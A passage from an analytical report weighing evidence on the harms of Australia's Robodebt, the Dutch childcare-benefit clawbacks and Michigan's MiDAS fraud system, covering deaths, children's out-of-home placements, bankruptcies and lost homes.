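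The timing is the strongest evidence that the notice contributed to his death, because an unrelated event is much less likely to intervene in a few hours than in a few months. But the timing doesn't show what else he was dealing with, or how he would have responded to the same notice at another time.

Kath Madgwick told the Commission that she had written to Stuart Robert, then the minister for government services, and had received no reply, "not even a 'sorry for your loss'". But the government apparently dealt with the debt within about a day of hearing of the death.

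Justice Beach thanked her and Jenny Miller for their fortitude when he approved the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Three months later, she wrote in the petition that the Commonwealth was using the waiver as an excuse to exclude her from the class action. News reports confirm that Jarrad died after a Robodebt notice, but her account is the only source for the waiver, its date and the exclusion.

 

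The settlement's published terms do not exclude debts simply because they were waived. Relatives can claim even if the government never collected anything from the person who died. They cannot claim if the debt was calculated without averaging, from income details the person had supplied. They must also show that the assertion of the debt contributed to the death, which could be difficult if the department's records date Jarrad's debt to 4 June. Either rule might explain the exclusion, but Kath Madgwick attributes it to the waiver.

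### What the figure of 2,030 deaths counts

Social media posts often claim that Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths. The number dates from 2018, when Siewert asked the Department of Human Services how many people had died after receiving letters under the scheme. The department replied that 2,030 had died between July 2016 and October 2018.

McCutchan explains that the department counted recipients of its 925,000 discrepancy letters who later died of any cause. Someone who received a letter in 2016 and died of cancer in 2018 would be included. Of the roughly 2,000 people counted, only 812 had gone on to receive a debt notice.

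The department had classified 663 of the 2,030 as vulnerable, a label that covered problems such as homelessness, domestic violence and mental ill health. The true number may be higher, because some people may have lost the label while they were still in difficulty. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended removing any feature that let these labels expire automatically.

Annette Musolino, a senior official at Services Australia, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the figure of 2,030 deaths implied "certainly no causation and certainly no linkage to suicide". She had an interest in saying so, but she was right about the figure, because the agency did not record causes of death. Jane Pirkis, who directs the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, estimated that about 6,500 people died by suicide across Australia over the same period. If all 2,030 deaths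 had been suicides, the recipients of these letters, under 4 per cent of the population, would have accounted for almost a third of the national total. Pirkis thought that unlikely, though she did not doubt that Robodebt had led to some suicides.

The figure also leaves out deaths after Robodebt letters in the scheme's first year and last 13 months, including Jarrad Madgwick's.

### Did Robodebt raise the suicide rate?

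Robodebt added to the number of suicides if even one of the people the Commission described would otherwise have lived. The size of the increase is still unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to estimate how many recipients would have died by suicide without the scheme.

The total of 2,030 deaths cannot show whether there were any extra deaths, because the answer changes with small differences in the assumed normal death rate. For a rough calculation, suppose each letter went to a different person and the department sent them at an even pace over the 28 months. The count would then cover an average of 14 months after each letter. If we assume that people like these normally died at a rate of 2 per 1,000 a year, about 2,160 would have died in that time anyway, slightly more than the department counted. If we assume a rate of 1.5 per 1,000, the expected number falls to about 1,620,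 some 410 fewer than the department counted.

Researchers would also need the causes of death. They could link the department's records of who received a letter, and when, to the national register of deaths. They would then match affected people with unaffected people who share their measured characteristics, such as age, sex, health and time on benefits, and compare the two groups.

Choosing unaffected people for comparison would be difficult. The general population is healthier than people who have claimed benefits, so comparing against it could make Robodebt look deadlier than it was. Comparing against other benefit recipients might make it look less deadly, because people received letters for having earned wages during the year, and those well enough to work probably had a lower risk of suicide than those who could not. The best comparison might be between people with similar discrepancies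 whom the department contacted at different times, provided it did not decide whom to contact first based on their circumstances.

Even a well-designed study could miss a real effect. At the national rate, a group the size of the letter recipients would have had roughly 120 suicides over an average of 14 months. A count of that size varies by chance by about 11, its square root, and researchers usually look for a difference of at least twice that before they rule out chance. A debt programme could therefore easily cause 15 additional suicides without a study detecting them. The lack of a measured rise is weak evidence that the families were mistaken.

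No such study seems to exist. McCutchan reported in August 2023 that Pirkis knew of no statistical analysis. Shepparton News reported that during the inquiry its senior counsel, Justin Greggery, said the Commission would try to work out how departmental data could show the number of suicides. Services Australia could not supply figures, and the final report found it "difficult to see how such information could be reliably gathered". That is a fair judgement about identifying every individual death, but a matched comparison would only need to estimate how many more people died than expected. The department was able to count 2,030 deaths, which suggests that it had at least some of the necessary records.

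### What ministers and officials knew

The Commission could rely on letters and internal records for this part of its inquiry. Osborne reports its findings for the news agency AAP in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. The Commission found that by July 2017, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had identified the scheme's impact as a factor. He did not order a comprehensive review or consider whether the harm to vulnerable people was serious enough to stop the scheme.

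One of the two was Rhys Cauzzo. After the media reported his death, senior officials tried to distance it from the department's processes. The Commission considered this typical of executives who were more concerned with controlling the story than with whether the scheme was fair or lawful. Tudge asked for an investigation so that he could write to Cauzzo's mother, Jenny Miller, that he was confident the department had acted correctly. He wrote that the department had handled her son's case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The Commission found the letter misleading because the department had made more than a minor error and had not handled the case appropriately.

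The other person cannot have been Jarrad Madgwick, who died almost two years later. It may have been the unnamed person who received a discrepancy letter in 2017.

Tudge denied being indifferent. He said it was standard practice to investigate every suicide linked to Centrelink, and that its social workers handled about 5,000 referrals a year for people at risk of suicide. Part of this defence is reasonable, because a minister responsible for millions of people on low incomes will hear of suicides whatever policies he adopts, and two deaths could not prove that a particular programme was dangerous.

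But two families had independently named the same scheme, which was a reason to examine it. The Commission's criticism of him did not assume that he had proof. The department's reviews of individual cases were a poor substitute for examining the scheme, because a review of whether staff followed the procedure can show that they did even when the procedure is unlawful. The Commission wrote that the deaths had not led either responsible department to conduct a "substantive or systemic review" of inaccurate and illegal debts.

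The 5,000 referrals also weaken Tudge's defence because they mean the department knew that many of the people it dealt with were at risk before it sent out hundreds of thousands of letters. Nieves Murray, chief executive of Suicide Prevention Australia, argued that public servants should warn ministers when a policy is likely to increase distress and endanger lives, as well as when it may be illegal.

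In his 2026 judgment, Justice Beach agreed that Tudge had not dealt properly with reports of suicides. He relied on the Commission's report, so his view adds legal authority but no new evidence. The Commission's finding is firm enough without it and does not depend on proving what caused either death. Tudge knew of both deaths by July 2017, and the department was still using averages to raise debts when Jarrad Madgwick received his notice in May 2019.

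## Did the Dutch clawbacks cause children to be taken from their homes?

*Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) ("Child protection and the benefits affair"), a study by Statistics Netherlands (CBS), compared 4,100 victims of wrongful clawbacks with 4,100 similar parents. It found that courts had intervened to protect children about equally often in both groups. The Hamer committee (formally the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, chaired by Mariëtte Hamer) used interviews and case files for its report, *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) ("Legacy of injustice"). It concluded that many of the children removed from affected families could have stayed at home.

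Both findings can be right. The clawbacks very probably led to the removal of some children. The CBS figures make a large increase across all affected families unlikely, but they do not rule out that courts intervened in a few hundred families only because of a clawback.

### Counting the children

An out-of-home placement moves a child from the parents' home to relatives, a foster family or an institution. A juvenile judge can authorise it, or the parents can formally agree to it. Few people connected these placements with the benefits scandal until September 2021, when the columnist Harriët Duurvoort wrote in *de Volkskrant* about an affected mother who had lost her daughter to the care system. Members of parliament asked questions, and the minister for legal protection asked CBS how many children were involved. CBS's count rose with each update.

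| Children | Period | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,115 | 2015–2020 | CBS, October 2021: children of recognised victims who were under a court's protection measure and also in residential or foster care |
| 1,675 | 2015–2021 | CBS, May 2022: an update of the same count |
| 2,090 | January 2015–June 2022 | CBS's latest update |
| 3,532 | Placement dates unknown | Justice ministry: children of victims for whom a juvenile judge authorised a placement, including one with the other parent |

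The CBS total nearly doubled, partly because the period grew by 18 months and probably also because the government was still recognising new victims. CBS put the 2,090 children at 3.1 per cent of the roughly 68,000 whose parents were recognised victims. But the Hamer committee pointed out that more than 100,000 children had received money from the children's compensation scheme by the end of 2024. If the same 3.1 per cent applied to them, about 3,100 would have been placed, which would explain most of the gap between the CBS figure and the ministry's 3,532. Moves to the other parent may explain some of the rest.

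All four figures leave out placements that were formally voluntary. Parents told the committee they had agreed to some of these because a youth worker had warned them that a court measure would follow if they refused. The committee therefore suspected that the real total was much higher. A more recent estimate is nearly 5,000.

The same figures may overstate how many children were placed because of the clawbacks, since they include children of affected parents who were placed for any reason. The ministry's list doesn't give the dates of the placement or the first wrongful clawback, so some of these children may have left home before their parents received any demand.

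It is also unclear how many children returned to their parents. Of the 2,090 in the latest CBS count, 645 were still in placement in mid-2022, so about 1,445 were not. A later statement that only 5 per cent had returned to their parents seems hard to reconcile with this. Age explains part of the difference, because young people leave the child protection system at 18 whether or not they go home, and 68 per cent of the children (about 1,420) were 12 or older when they were placed. But if only 5 per cent of the 2,090 went home, or about 105, some 1,340 others would have had to leave placement without returning to their parents. That is almost as many as were 12 or older when placed, and some of those were surely still under 18 in mid-2022. The two figures can't be reconciled as they stand, and they probably cover different children or define a return differently.

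### What CBS compared

The Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which supervises child protection, asked CBS to find out whether the clawbacks had made court intervention more likely. CBS looked at child protection measures, which a judge imposes when a child's safety or development is under threat. Under a supervision order, a judge limits the parents' authority, but they remain responsible for raising the child, and many of these children continue to live at home. A guardianship measure ends the parents' authority and gives it to a guardian. CBS did not have the data to test out-of-home placements separately, so its result covers all protection measures.

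CBS wanted to follow each family from the year before its first wrongful correction until three years after it, so it needed a reliable date for that correction. By July 2022 the government had recognised more than 25,000 victims, but only the roughly 7,500 files it had fully reviewed contained such a date. CBS's child protection records ran from 2011 to 2021, which limited the study to 4,885 people first affected between 2012 and 2018. CBS then excluded those who had received no childcare allowance in the year of the correction or the five years before, because it could not find good comparisons for them, leaving 4,100 people in the study.

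These families already differed from other recipients of the allowance before the first wrongful correction. About half were single-parent households, and 44 per cent were in the poorest fifth of Dutch households, compared with 11 per cent of other recipients. Even after CBS adjusted for income and several other characteristics, the odds of becoming a victim were about nine times as high for parents of Turkish or Surinamese origin as for parents of Dutch origin. CBS thought this pattern reflected the tax administration's risk model, although parents could also come under suspicion in other ways.

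In the year before the first correction, about 3 per cent of these families also already had a child under a court-ordered protection measure, compared with less than 1 per cent of other recipients.

CBS allowed for these earlier differences by matching each victim with one similar parent. The two had to have the same origin and number of children, and CBS compared them over the same years. Among the parents who met those conditions, it chose the one with the closest propensity score, the estimated probability of becoming a victim based on ten characteristics. These included income, education, household type, arrears on health insurance, use of mental healthcare and whether the police had registered anyone in the household as a crime suspect. CBS measured them before the first correction, so the clawback could not have affected them.

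| Families with a protection measure | Victims | Matched parents | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the year before | About 3% | About 3% | Under 1% |
| At any time in the three years after | About 4% | About 4% | About 1% |

The yearly rate among victims stayed between 2.5 and 3 per cent throughout and didn't rise above the rate among the matched parents. It should have done so if the clawbacks had commonly driven families into the child protection system.

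### The heading that CBS corrected

CBS published the study on 1 November 2022 and stated in a summary heading that being affected "does not raise the chance of child protection measures". On 30 January 2023, it changed the heading to say that it had found no evidence of an increase "on average". It made similar changes to two headings in its news release but did not change the study's content or conclusions.

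The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* gives the details and corrects the Inspectorate's own letter about the study. The Inspectorate had written that the CBS analyses demonstrated that the scandal had not raised the chance of a child protection measure. In the addendum, it also adopted the new wording.

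CBS claimed in the original heading that the effect was zero, but in the corrected one only that it could not distinguish the effect from zero. How much that tells us depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. The correction was also incomplete, because CBS left an unqualified statement in the conclusions that, on average, being affected had not led to extra measures.

A rough calculation suggests how large a difference CBS could have missed. With 4,100 families in each group and a rate of 4 per cent in both, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 4,100), or about 0.43 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or 0.85 points either way.

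A test in the study's appendix also takes account of the year before. Among victims, the share of families with a measure rose from 2.6 per cent in that year to 4.0 per cent over the three years after. Among the matched parents, it rose from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent. Both shares rose at least partly because courts had three years to act rather than one. The increase was 0.1 percentage points larger among victims, with a standard error of 0.6, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 points smaller to 1.3 points larger.

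That range is wider than the rough calculation suggests because the figures for the year before are also uncertain. It may be too wide, since CBS treated the earlier and later figures as if they came from different families, even though a family with a measure in one year often still has it in the next.

At the top of the range, 13 of every 1,000 affected families would have had a measure only because of a clawback, or about 50 of the 4,100 families in the study. If the same rate applied to all 25,000 victims recognised by mid-2022, that would be more than 300 families, nearly a third of those with a measure. The best single estimate is still close to zero, and the figures are strong evidence against clawbacks having doubled the rate from 2 to 4 per cent.

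These results are much weaker evidence about placements, because placements are rarer than measures. The latest CBS count, 3.1 per cent of children in seven and a half years, works out at about 1.2 per cent in three years if placements were spread evenly. If clawbacks had caused half of those placements, about 0.6 per cent of children would have lost their home because of a clawback. That would be terrible, but an increase of roughly that size in the number of families with a measure would fall well inside the margin. The comparison is approximate because one figure counts children and the other counts families. CBS therefore can't rule out that clawbacks caused a large share of the placements.

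### What an average can hide

CBS had no information about the size of the debts, so it counted a parent who had to repay €1,500 the same as one who had to repay €50,000. It suggested that very large debts might have led to more child protection measures even if smaller debts had not.

Suppose one family in ten had a ruinous debt that doubled its chance of a court-ordered child protection measure from 4 to 8 per cent, while the other nine were unaffected. The average for all ten would rise only to 4.4 per cent. The study would probably miss this increase, even though one in 25 of the heavily indebted families would have a measure solely because of the clawback.

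CBS looked for larger effects among low-income families, single parents and parents with a migration background, and found none that it could distinguish from chance. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.8 points for families outside the poorest fifth and a decrease of about 0.7 points for families in it. Chance could easily have produced this difference, but if it were real, it would be consistent with clawbacks doing most damage to families that had been managing well. CBS did not define any of these groups by how much the parents owed.

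The timing may also have hidden some cases. CBS's three-year period started with the first wrongful correction in the tax administration's records, but a parent might not have felt the consequences until the money was collected. If the debt grew for several years before the family broke down, a court might have intervened after the period ended. Some parents told the Hamer committee about other families who had fled abroad, for example to Belgium, to escape the tax administration and child protection. If any of these families were in the study, their children may have disappeared from the Dutch records.

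The matched parents may also have included victims. CBS removed everyone the government had recognised as a victim by July 2022, along with their households, but many more victims came forward or were recognised later. Since CBS chose the matched parents for their resemblance to known victims, some of them may well have suffered wrongful clawbacks, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

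Other weaknesses could have had the opposite effect. Officials may have been more likely to pursue families with problems missing from CBS's records, such as a long conflict between separated parents. CBS would then have found more measures among victims even if the clawbacks had no effect. It found no such excess, so either this bias was small or it hid a reduction caused by the clawbacks, which seems unlikely.

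CBS recommended further work. The Inspectorate planned to interview families and professionals for its own investigation into whether the government's failure had extended to child protection. Several parties objected that the inspectorates were in effect judging their own work, since they had supervised the system without noticing the problem. The minister set up the Hamer committee in response.

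### What parents, children and files showed

The committee's members included people with personal experience of the scandal, a former juvenile judge and academics. It held formal interviews and group sessions with 35 children, many of them now adults, and 64 parents. It also consulted about 25 experts and analysed nearly 80 children's files from the courts, the Child Protection Board and the agencies that carry out court measures. (The Board investigates a child's situation and advises the judge.)

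The Hamer committee tried to establish how each family had been doing before the first clawback. It divided most of them into three groups.

- About a quarter had had no significant problems. The committee thought that child protection agencies would very probably never have become involved with them without the clawback.
- Slightly more than a quarter had had problems that the parents could manage, for example with housing or their relationship. The committee thought it highly likely that these families would have avoided a placement or needed only lighter help.
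- Slightly more than a quarter had already had serious problems, such as addiction, severe mental illness, domestic violence or sexual abuse. Here the committee found it hard to say whether the child would have stayed at home without the clawback.

Of the remaining families, some had a supervision order but no child taken from home, some had a child taken before the first clawback, and others had not provided enough information.

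The parents described how a debt could endanger a child. When the allowance stopped, many could no longer afford childcare, and most of those interviewed lost their job or their place on a course. They fell behind with rent and energy bills, borrowed at high cost and hid from bailiffs. About half said the consequences had seriously damaged their relationship with their partner. One parent lost all their benefits, could no longer pay the rent and became homeless. This parent went abroad with a violent partner because they had nowhere else to sleep.

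By the time a youth worker visited, the original repayment demand might be years old, and the worker saw broken furniture, exhausted parents and quarrelling children. One mother's file listed neglect as the reason for a placement. She told the committee that she could not afford a washing machine but that her son had never gone to school dirty. Another child went begging because the parents had no money, and the begging became one of the arguments for a placement.

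When the possible link with the scandal became public, the child protection agencies said they had never removed a child because of debts. The committee confirmed that debt never appeared as the direct reason in the cases it examined. Judges' decisions and the reports behind them emphasised the child's behaviour, the parents' ability to raise the child or a threat to the child's development. But the committee concluded that in most of these cases the clawback had at least partly caused the unsafe situation.

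The files support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They usually listed money problems among other risks, but their writers almost never examined how those problems had affected the family. A file that doesn't give debt as a reason is therefore poor evidence that debt didn't matter. But without such an examination, a file can't show that debt was decisive either, so the committee had to rely mostly on what families told it.

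Sometimes the wrongful decision affected the child protection case more directly. Parents said that the accusation of fraud had entered their files without their knowledge, and that professionals had sometimes taken their denials as a further sign of bad parenting. The accusation came from the tax administration, so the professionals had little reason to doubt it, and it became evidence in child protection decisions.

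### How far the interviews can be generalised

Families registered themselves after the committee invited them through a website, social media and postcards. The committee recruited mainly from the ministry's list of court-authorised placements, so it learned less about voluntary ones. Parents who blamed the clawback for losing their child had more reason to come forward than parents who blamed something else or did not want to revisit what happened. Many were also recalling events from about ten years earlier, and were doing so after the government had admitted wronging them.

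The parents' accounts may still be true. They know, for example, whether they paid the rent before the allowance stopped. But to estimate how much the clawback raised the risk of losing a child, researchers would also need to know how often families with the same debt kept their children, and they can't learn that from interviews with families who lost a child.

The Hamer committee wanted statistics on the incomes, education, housing and household composition of affected families before the scandal and in 2024, but CBS refused to supply them despite repeated discussions. The committee reasonably called this an obstacle to its work. The data could have shown whether the families it interviewed resembled other affected families, but without a comparison group they could not have shown whether the clawbacks caused children to be taken from their homes.

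The committee's summary goes further than its own classification of the families supports. It attributes children's placement outside the home to the effects of the scandal in almost all the families the committee spoke to. The more detailed chapter supports that conclusion with some confidence for slightly over half of them, those with no previous problems or manageable ones. For families with serious earlier problems, the chapter shows that the clawback made things worse, but not that the child would otherwise have stayed at home.

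The narrower conclusion is persuasive, because it would be strange if demands for tens of thousands of euros, made to low-income parents who had done nothing wrong, had never led to a child's removal. In 2020 *De Telegraaf* reported the case of Janet, a divorced mother in The Hague who had to repay €40,000 within two years. She became depressed, child protection workers removed her 13-year-old son, and she had no contact with him for four months. A newspaper story can't prove that he would have stayed at home without the debt, but the sequence is plausible, and the committee heard many similar accounts.

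CBS's result is not evidence against such cases. The committee formally interviewed 70 families. Even if the clawback had been decisive in every case, these families would be less than 0.3 per cent of the 25,000 victims recognised by mid-2022, far too few to show up in the CBS comparison.

The two sources come closer to conflicting over the committee's claim that the scandal played a large role in most placements. Evidence from seventy self-selected families can't establish this for several thousand children, and CBS can't refute it because it did not test placements separately and its margin is too wide. A matched comparison of placements that included the size of each debt would be the obvious way to test the claim. CBS said it could investigate the effect of very large debts if it received more information.

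### Money also kept children away

A clawback could prolong a placement it had not caused. Parents' accounts and case files showed that agencies regularly required stable finances and housing before a child could return, and sometimes required parents to have their own home and a steady income. Parents with growing debts could not always meet these conditions. Some could not afford the fare to visit their child, and the Hamer committee found that agencies and judges had sometimes taken the missed visits as a lack of interest.

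Delay then counted against the parents. Agencies often worked on the principle that long uncertainty harms a child and that returning home becomes less desirable after more than two years away. A family that needed five years to recover from a debt could therefore lose its chance of getting the child back before it had recovered.

Child Protection Board figures cited by the committee suggest that this happened often. In 2023, 6 per cent of the protection measures requested were for ending parental authority after a supervision order or placement. Among parents affected by the scandal, the share was 29 per cent. The comparison is rough, because affected parents differed from others in many ways and the figures may cover different years. But it suggests a harm that CBS's main test could not detect, because CBS counted whether a family had a measure at any time in three years. A child who came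 home after two months counted the same as one who never came home.

### What placement did to the children

Many of the children lost touch with their families, and nobody has been able to repair the damage. Some did not know why they had been removed and concluded their parents had given them up. Others believed their parents had committed fraud or wasted money. When they learned as adults that the government had been wrong, they felt guilty for blaming their parents. About a third of the families described damaged relationships between siblings, who had sometimes grown up in different places.

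Placement also interrupted their education. Children often had to leave their school, and institutions offered limited teaching. Many ended up at a level below their ability or left without a diploma, and some are now too afraid of debt to borrow for further study. According to the Hamer committee, many still have panic attacks, worry constantly or withdraw from other people. Some experienced violence or sexual abuse where they were placed.

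The committee expected these effects to reach the next generation, because people who fear child protection may not seek help with their own children. One young person said that, as a parent, they would never let youth care workers in. This concern is reasonable, but it is still a prediction, since most of these young people do not have children yet.

The strongest objection to this account is that some placements protected children. More than a quarter of the families interviewed had serious problems before the first clawback, including violence and sexual abuse, and a child left in such a home might have suffered worse harm than a disrupted education. The committee accepted that a placement can be necessary, especially when a child is in immediate danger, and that successful interventions may have escaped its attention. Children whose placement went well may have been less inclined to talk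 to the committee. The interviews also can't separate the effects of placement from those of earlier home life, because that would require comparing these children with similar children who stayed with their parents.

But a placement can be justified and still result from the clawback. If debt led a parent into depression or back to a violent partner, a judge may have been right to remove the child from a home that had become unsafe. Better court decisions would not have prevented such a removal, but the child would not have had to leave if the tax administration had never demanded the money.

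Cancelling the debt did not end the placement either, since the stated ground for it was the child's safety. One parent told the committee that by the time a court again recognised their home as safe for the children, the eldest daughter and a son no longer wanted to live there. Another parent said that debts can be repaid sooner or later, but "I have lost the time with my son".

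## What is known about the bankruptcies and lost homes?

About 1,100 people in Michigan filed for bankruptcy after MiDAS falsely accused them of fraud, according to the most widely quoted count. Individual cases show clearly how an accusation could make someone insolvent, but the total is much weaker evidence of how often that happened, because the people who quote it don't explain how it was calculated. Nobody appears to have counted the lost homes.

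### From US$3,000 to bankruptcy

Nancy DeRocco worked for a credit card processing company near Detroit. The unemployment agency decided it had overpaid her by about US$3,000 in 2012. With a penalty and interest, it demanded more than US$14,000. She told Bridge Michigan that she learned of the fraud finding only after the agency had seized her tax refunds, which came to more than US$2,000. In the summer of 2015, the agency also began taking a quarter of her pay.

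Most of that debt was the penalty. The law provided that the agency "may" recover four times the disputed benefit, so it could have charged less. But the Michigan League for Public Policy (2020), a policy institute that supported the claimants in court, told the state's supreme court that the agency had charged everyone the maximum for years.

DeRocco asked the agency to waive the debt because she could not afford to pay it. The agency replied that the debt arose from fraud and "therefore cannot be waived". The fraud finding had multiplied her debt and then disqualified her from hardship relief, much as a label of malice or gross negligence ruled out a personal payment plan in the Netherlands. She filed for bankruptcy in October 2015, two months after the agency stopped using MiDAS alone to make fraud findings.

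DeRocco said that she had been "barely making it" and that the deductions from her pay "put me right over the edge". She might have gone bankrupt eventually without them, but losing a quarter of her pay a couple of months before the bankruptcy is a convincing immediate cause. It is less certain that the finding against her was false. Her lawyer, Jennifer Lord, who also led the state class action, said there was "absolutely no evidence" that DeRocco had deceived anyone. Bridge Michigan published her story six months before the agency finished reviewing its old cases.

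Other claimants faced the same pressure without going bankrupt. The take-home pay of Robert Nevins, who operated heavy equipment for the city of Lansing, fell from US$1,000 to about US$650 every two weeks. He fell behind on his bills, and when he worked overtime, the agency took more. In December 2016 a judge ordered the state to return US$6,000, but Nevins had spent US$2,000 on legal fees.

Michigan Public's *Caught in unemployment insurance "mess," Garden City man fined $25,000 for fraud* describes the case of David Vela, whom the agency accused of wrongly receiving US$6,500. The agency sent the notice to an old address and did nothing more when the post office returned it. By the time Vela found out, the demand had passed US$25,000. He worked 12-hour days to make up for the deductions, slept badly and argued with his wife. A judge ruled that the agency had wrongly taken more than US$4,800,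 and Vela got it back more than a month later. Both men had steady jobs and legal help, which probably explains much of the difference between their cases and DeRocco's.

Most demands were smaller than these. *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*, a news report, cites a memo listing nearly 27,000 fraud cases in 2014 and about US$57 million in penalties, or roughly US$2,100 per case. If every penalty was four times the benefit, the average demand was about US$2,600 before interest. That could cost someone without savings a month or two of rent, but it would seldom bankrupt a person with no other serious debts.

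### The agency followed people into bankruptcy court

A US bankruptcy court can end a person's legal duty to pay most debts, but federal law makes exceptions for debts that arose from fraud and for many government penalties. People accused of fraud through MiDAS could therefore go through bankruptcy and still owe the agency the full amount.

In a 2016 conference paper, *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, the Lansing bankruptcy lawyer Gerdes described how the agency used these exceptions. He wrote that for about three years it had been "aggressively pursuing" rulings that debts owed to it should survive bankruptcy. It would file a separate lawsuit within the person's bankruptcy case, covering both the benefit and the penalty. It might then ask the judge to rule without a trial, on the ground that its own finding had already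 settled whether there was fraud. This argument relied on collateral estoppel, a rule that stops people from rearguing an issue that another tribunal has properly decided.

Judges rejected that argument in at least three cases. In one, *Green*, Judge Boyd noted that the agency had held no hearing. Nobody could tell him who had examined the claim or what standard of proof that person had applied. The earliest of the three, *Turner*, dates from 2010, so the practice predates MiDAS, but the software gave the agency many more fraud findings to take to court. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies*, which summarises a Detroit Free Press story, describes an "explosion" of such lawsuits after MiDAS came into use.

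The reports that the agency pursued people during bankruptcy proceedings are therefore well founded, though the number of people is unclear. The rulings against the agency helped those who contested its claims. Others had a strong incentive to settle even if they had done nothing wrong, because otherwise the debt would survive the bankruptcy and the deductions from their wages would continue.

Walter Shapero, the judge who decided *Turner*, raised the problem with Michigan lawyers in January 2017, shortly after he retired. He thought some people had probably lost by default because they had no lawyer, or had one who did not understand the issue. He was unsure whether the new federal order pausing the agency's collections covered debts that a bankruptcy court had confirmed. He also worried that those judgments had reached people's credit reports and would "dog them for many years". Calton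 (2017) published his remarks in *From the Desk of Chair Judy B. Calton* and added that the local bankruptcy judges preferred to handle the matter case by case. She warned that the problems would persist for people whose bankruptcies had already closed.

This limits what the agency's later cancellations could achieve. If a bankruptcy court had ruled that a debt survived bankruptcy, the person might have to return to that court even after the agency reversed its finding. DeRocco's bankruptcy court had reduced her remaining balance from US$11,933.57 to a little over US$3,300, payable at US$200 a month. Even if the class action succeeded, she might not recover what she paid, because the payments could count as voluntary.

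### Where the figure of 1,100 comes from

Two Michigan House Democrats, Fred Durhal and Kevin Hertel, said in nearly identical statements that the agency itself had revealed that 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy "after being falsely accused of fraud". In Michigan Public's *Democrats propose bills to expand unemployment benefits and help those falsely accused* (2019), Lord blamed the false claims for at least 1,100 bankruptcies. FOX 2's *Michigan residents wrongly accused of unemployment fraud by glitch, allowed to sue* cites a Michigan Supreme Court document and states that the agency's error "caused" 1,100 families to file.

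These are probably three versions of one count, so they do not confirm one another. The claim also became stronger as people repeated it, from bankruptcies that followed an accusation to bankruptcies caused by one. If the number did come from the agency, it is fairly credible as a count of filings, since the agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but it would still include people who were going to file anyway.

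Many of the 1,100 people who filed for bankruptcy could have done so even without being accused. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and 1,100 is a little under 3 per cent of that number. If people who had recently been out of work normally filed for bankruptcy at a rate of 5 per 1,000 a year, 40,000 of them would file about 800 times over four years, and the accusations would account for the other 300. At half that rate, the accusations would account for 700. Some of the 1,100 may also have had findings that the agency upheld. The agency's 85 per cent reversal rate may understate how many, because the League's court brief cites a later agency press release that puts the rate at 70 per cent.

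The count could also be too low. People who did not yet know about the finding could not have listed the debt when they filed, and some insolvent people never file because they can't afford a lawyer.

Linking the agency's records to bankruptcy files would settle much of this. The agency knows whom it accused, when it first took their money and which findings it reversed. Bankruptcy files give the date of filing and list what the person owed to each creditor. Together, they would show how many people filed after the first seizure and whether the agency's demand was most of their debt. The demand is more likely to have caused the bankruptcy of someone who owed US$14,000 to the agency and US$1,000 to everyone else than that of someone who also owed US$150,000 in hospital bills. Researchers could then estimate the number of extra bankruptcies by comparing the accused with a matched group of unemployed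 people whom MiDAS had not accused.

Shapero pointed out that only the state could identify everyone involved, so outside researchers would need its help. The claims files from the class action might be a partial substitute, because the 2024 settlement offered extra money for a "traumatic life event". But only about 3,200 people joined it, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

### Lost homes

The evidence on foreclosures in Michigan is even thinner. Carr writes that many of those who sued lost their homes, citing a news report about the settlement. The Center for Civil Justice (2020), a legal charity, told the state's supreme court that the agency's actions had forced many people "to lose their houses". Groups that defend tenants and homeowners against eviction joined its brief. They were well placed to see such cases, but they were arguing for the claimants and gave no count.

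In a news story copied by the AI Incident Database, Steve Gray, who ran a University of Michigan legal clinic for unemployed people, described clients who were desperate because they expected to lose their homes. Jason Doss, the Ford worker whose pay the agency was still taking in 2017, was struggling to make his mortgage payments and relied on a 15-day grace period from his lender. These accounts describe people close to losing their homes, some of whom may have kept them. Michigan was also recovering from a severe recession and housing crash, so some of the people MiDAS accused would have faced foreclosure anyway. The seizures probably caused at least some foreclosures, but there is no sound basis for even a rough estimate. Matching county property records and eviction cases with the agency's list could provide one.

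The link between debts and lost homes is easier to believe in the Netherlands, where the debts were larger. The Irish Times' *Dutch scandal over families wrongly accused of benefit fraud deepens* reports that the clawbacks forced many couples to sell their homes, but gives no figure. The Hamer committee describes a couple who had just bought a house when they received a demand for €22,000. One of them stopped working because they could no longer pay for childcare, they separated, and they had to sell the house. Without a personal payment plan, repaying that debt over two years meant paying €917 a month, possibly just after the household had lost a salary.

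The committee composed that story from the experiences of many families, so nobody can check it as a single case. But it also interviewed children about what happened in their own homes. One described having to keep the door shut, with the doorbell disconnected, while creditors called and threatened eviction. Another said they moved with their mother to a smaller flat because she could no longer pay the rent, and that bailiffs took the sofa. These accounts are persuasive evidence of what happened to those families, but the committee sought out families who had lost a child, and their housing problems were probably worse than most victims' were.

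Robodebt was less likely than Michigan's system to bankrupt people by itself, because those who paid lost a little under A$2,000 on average and the penalty was far lower. People were more likely to borrow to pay, or to draw on their superannuation, the retirement savings that Australian employers must contribute to. Someone who has been on benefits for 26 weeks can usually withdraw up to A$10,000 a year from these savings in severe hardship. The refunds returned what each person had paid to the department, wherever the money came from, so the refund records don't show how many people did either.

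### Some losses are more permanent than others

Retirement savings are among the easiest of these losses to restore. If a 35-year-old withdrew A$5,000 to pay a false debt, and the fund would have grown by 4 per cent a year after inflation, the money would have been worth about A$16,200 at 65. Refunding A$5,000 five years later would not cover the lost growth, but paying about A$6,080 into the fund at that point would. The government only has to know about the withdrawal and agree to pay the extra amount.

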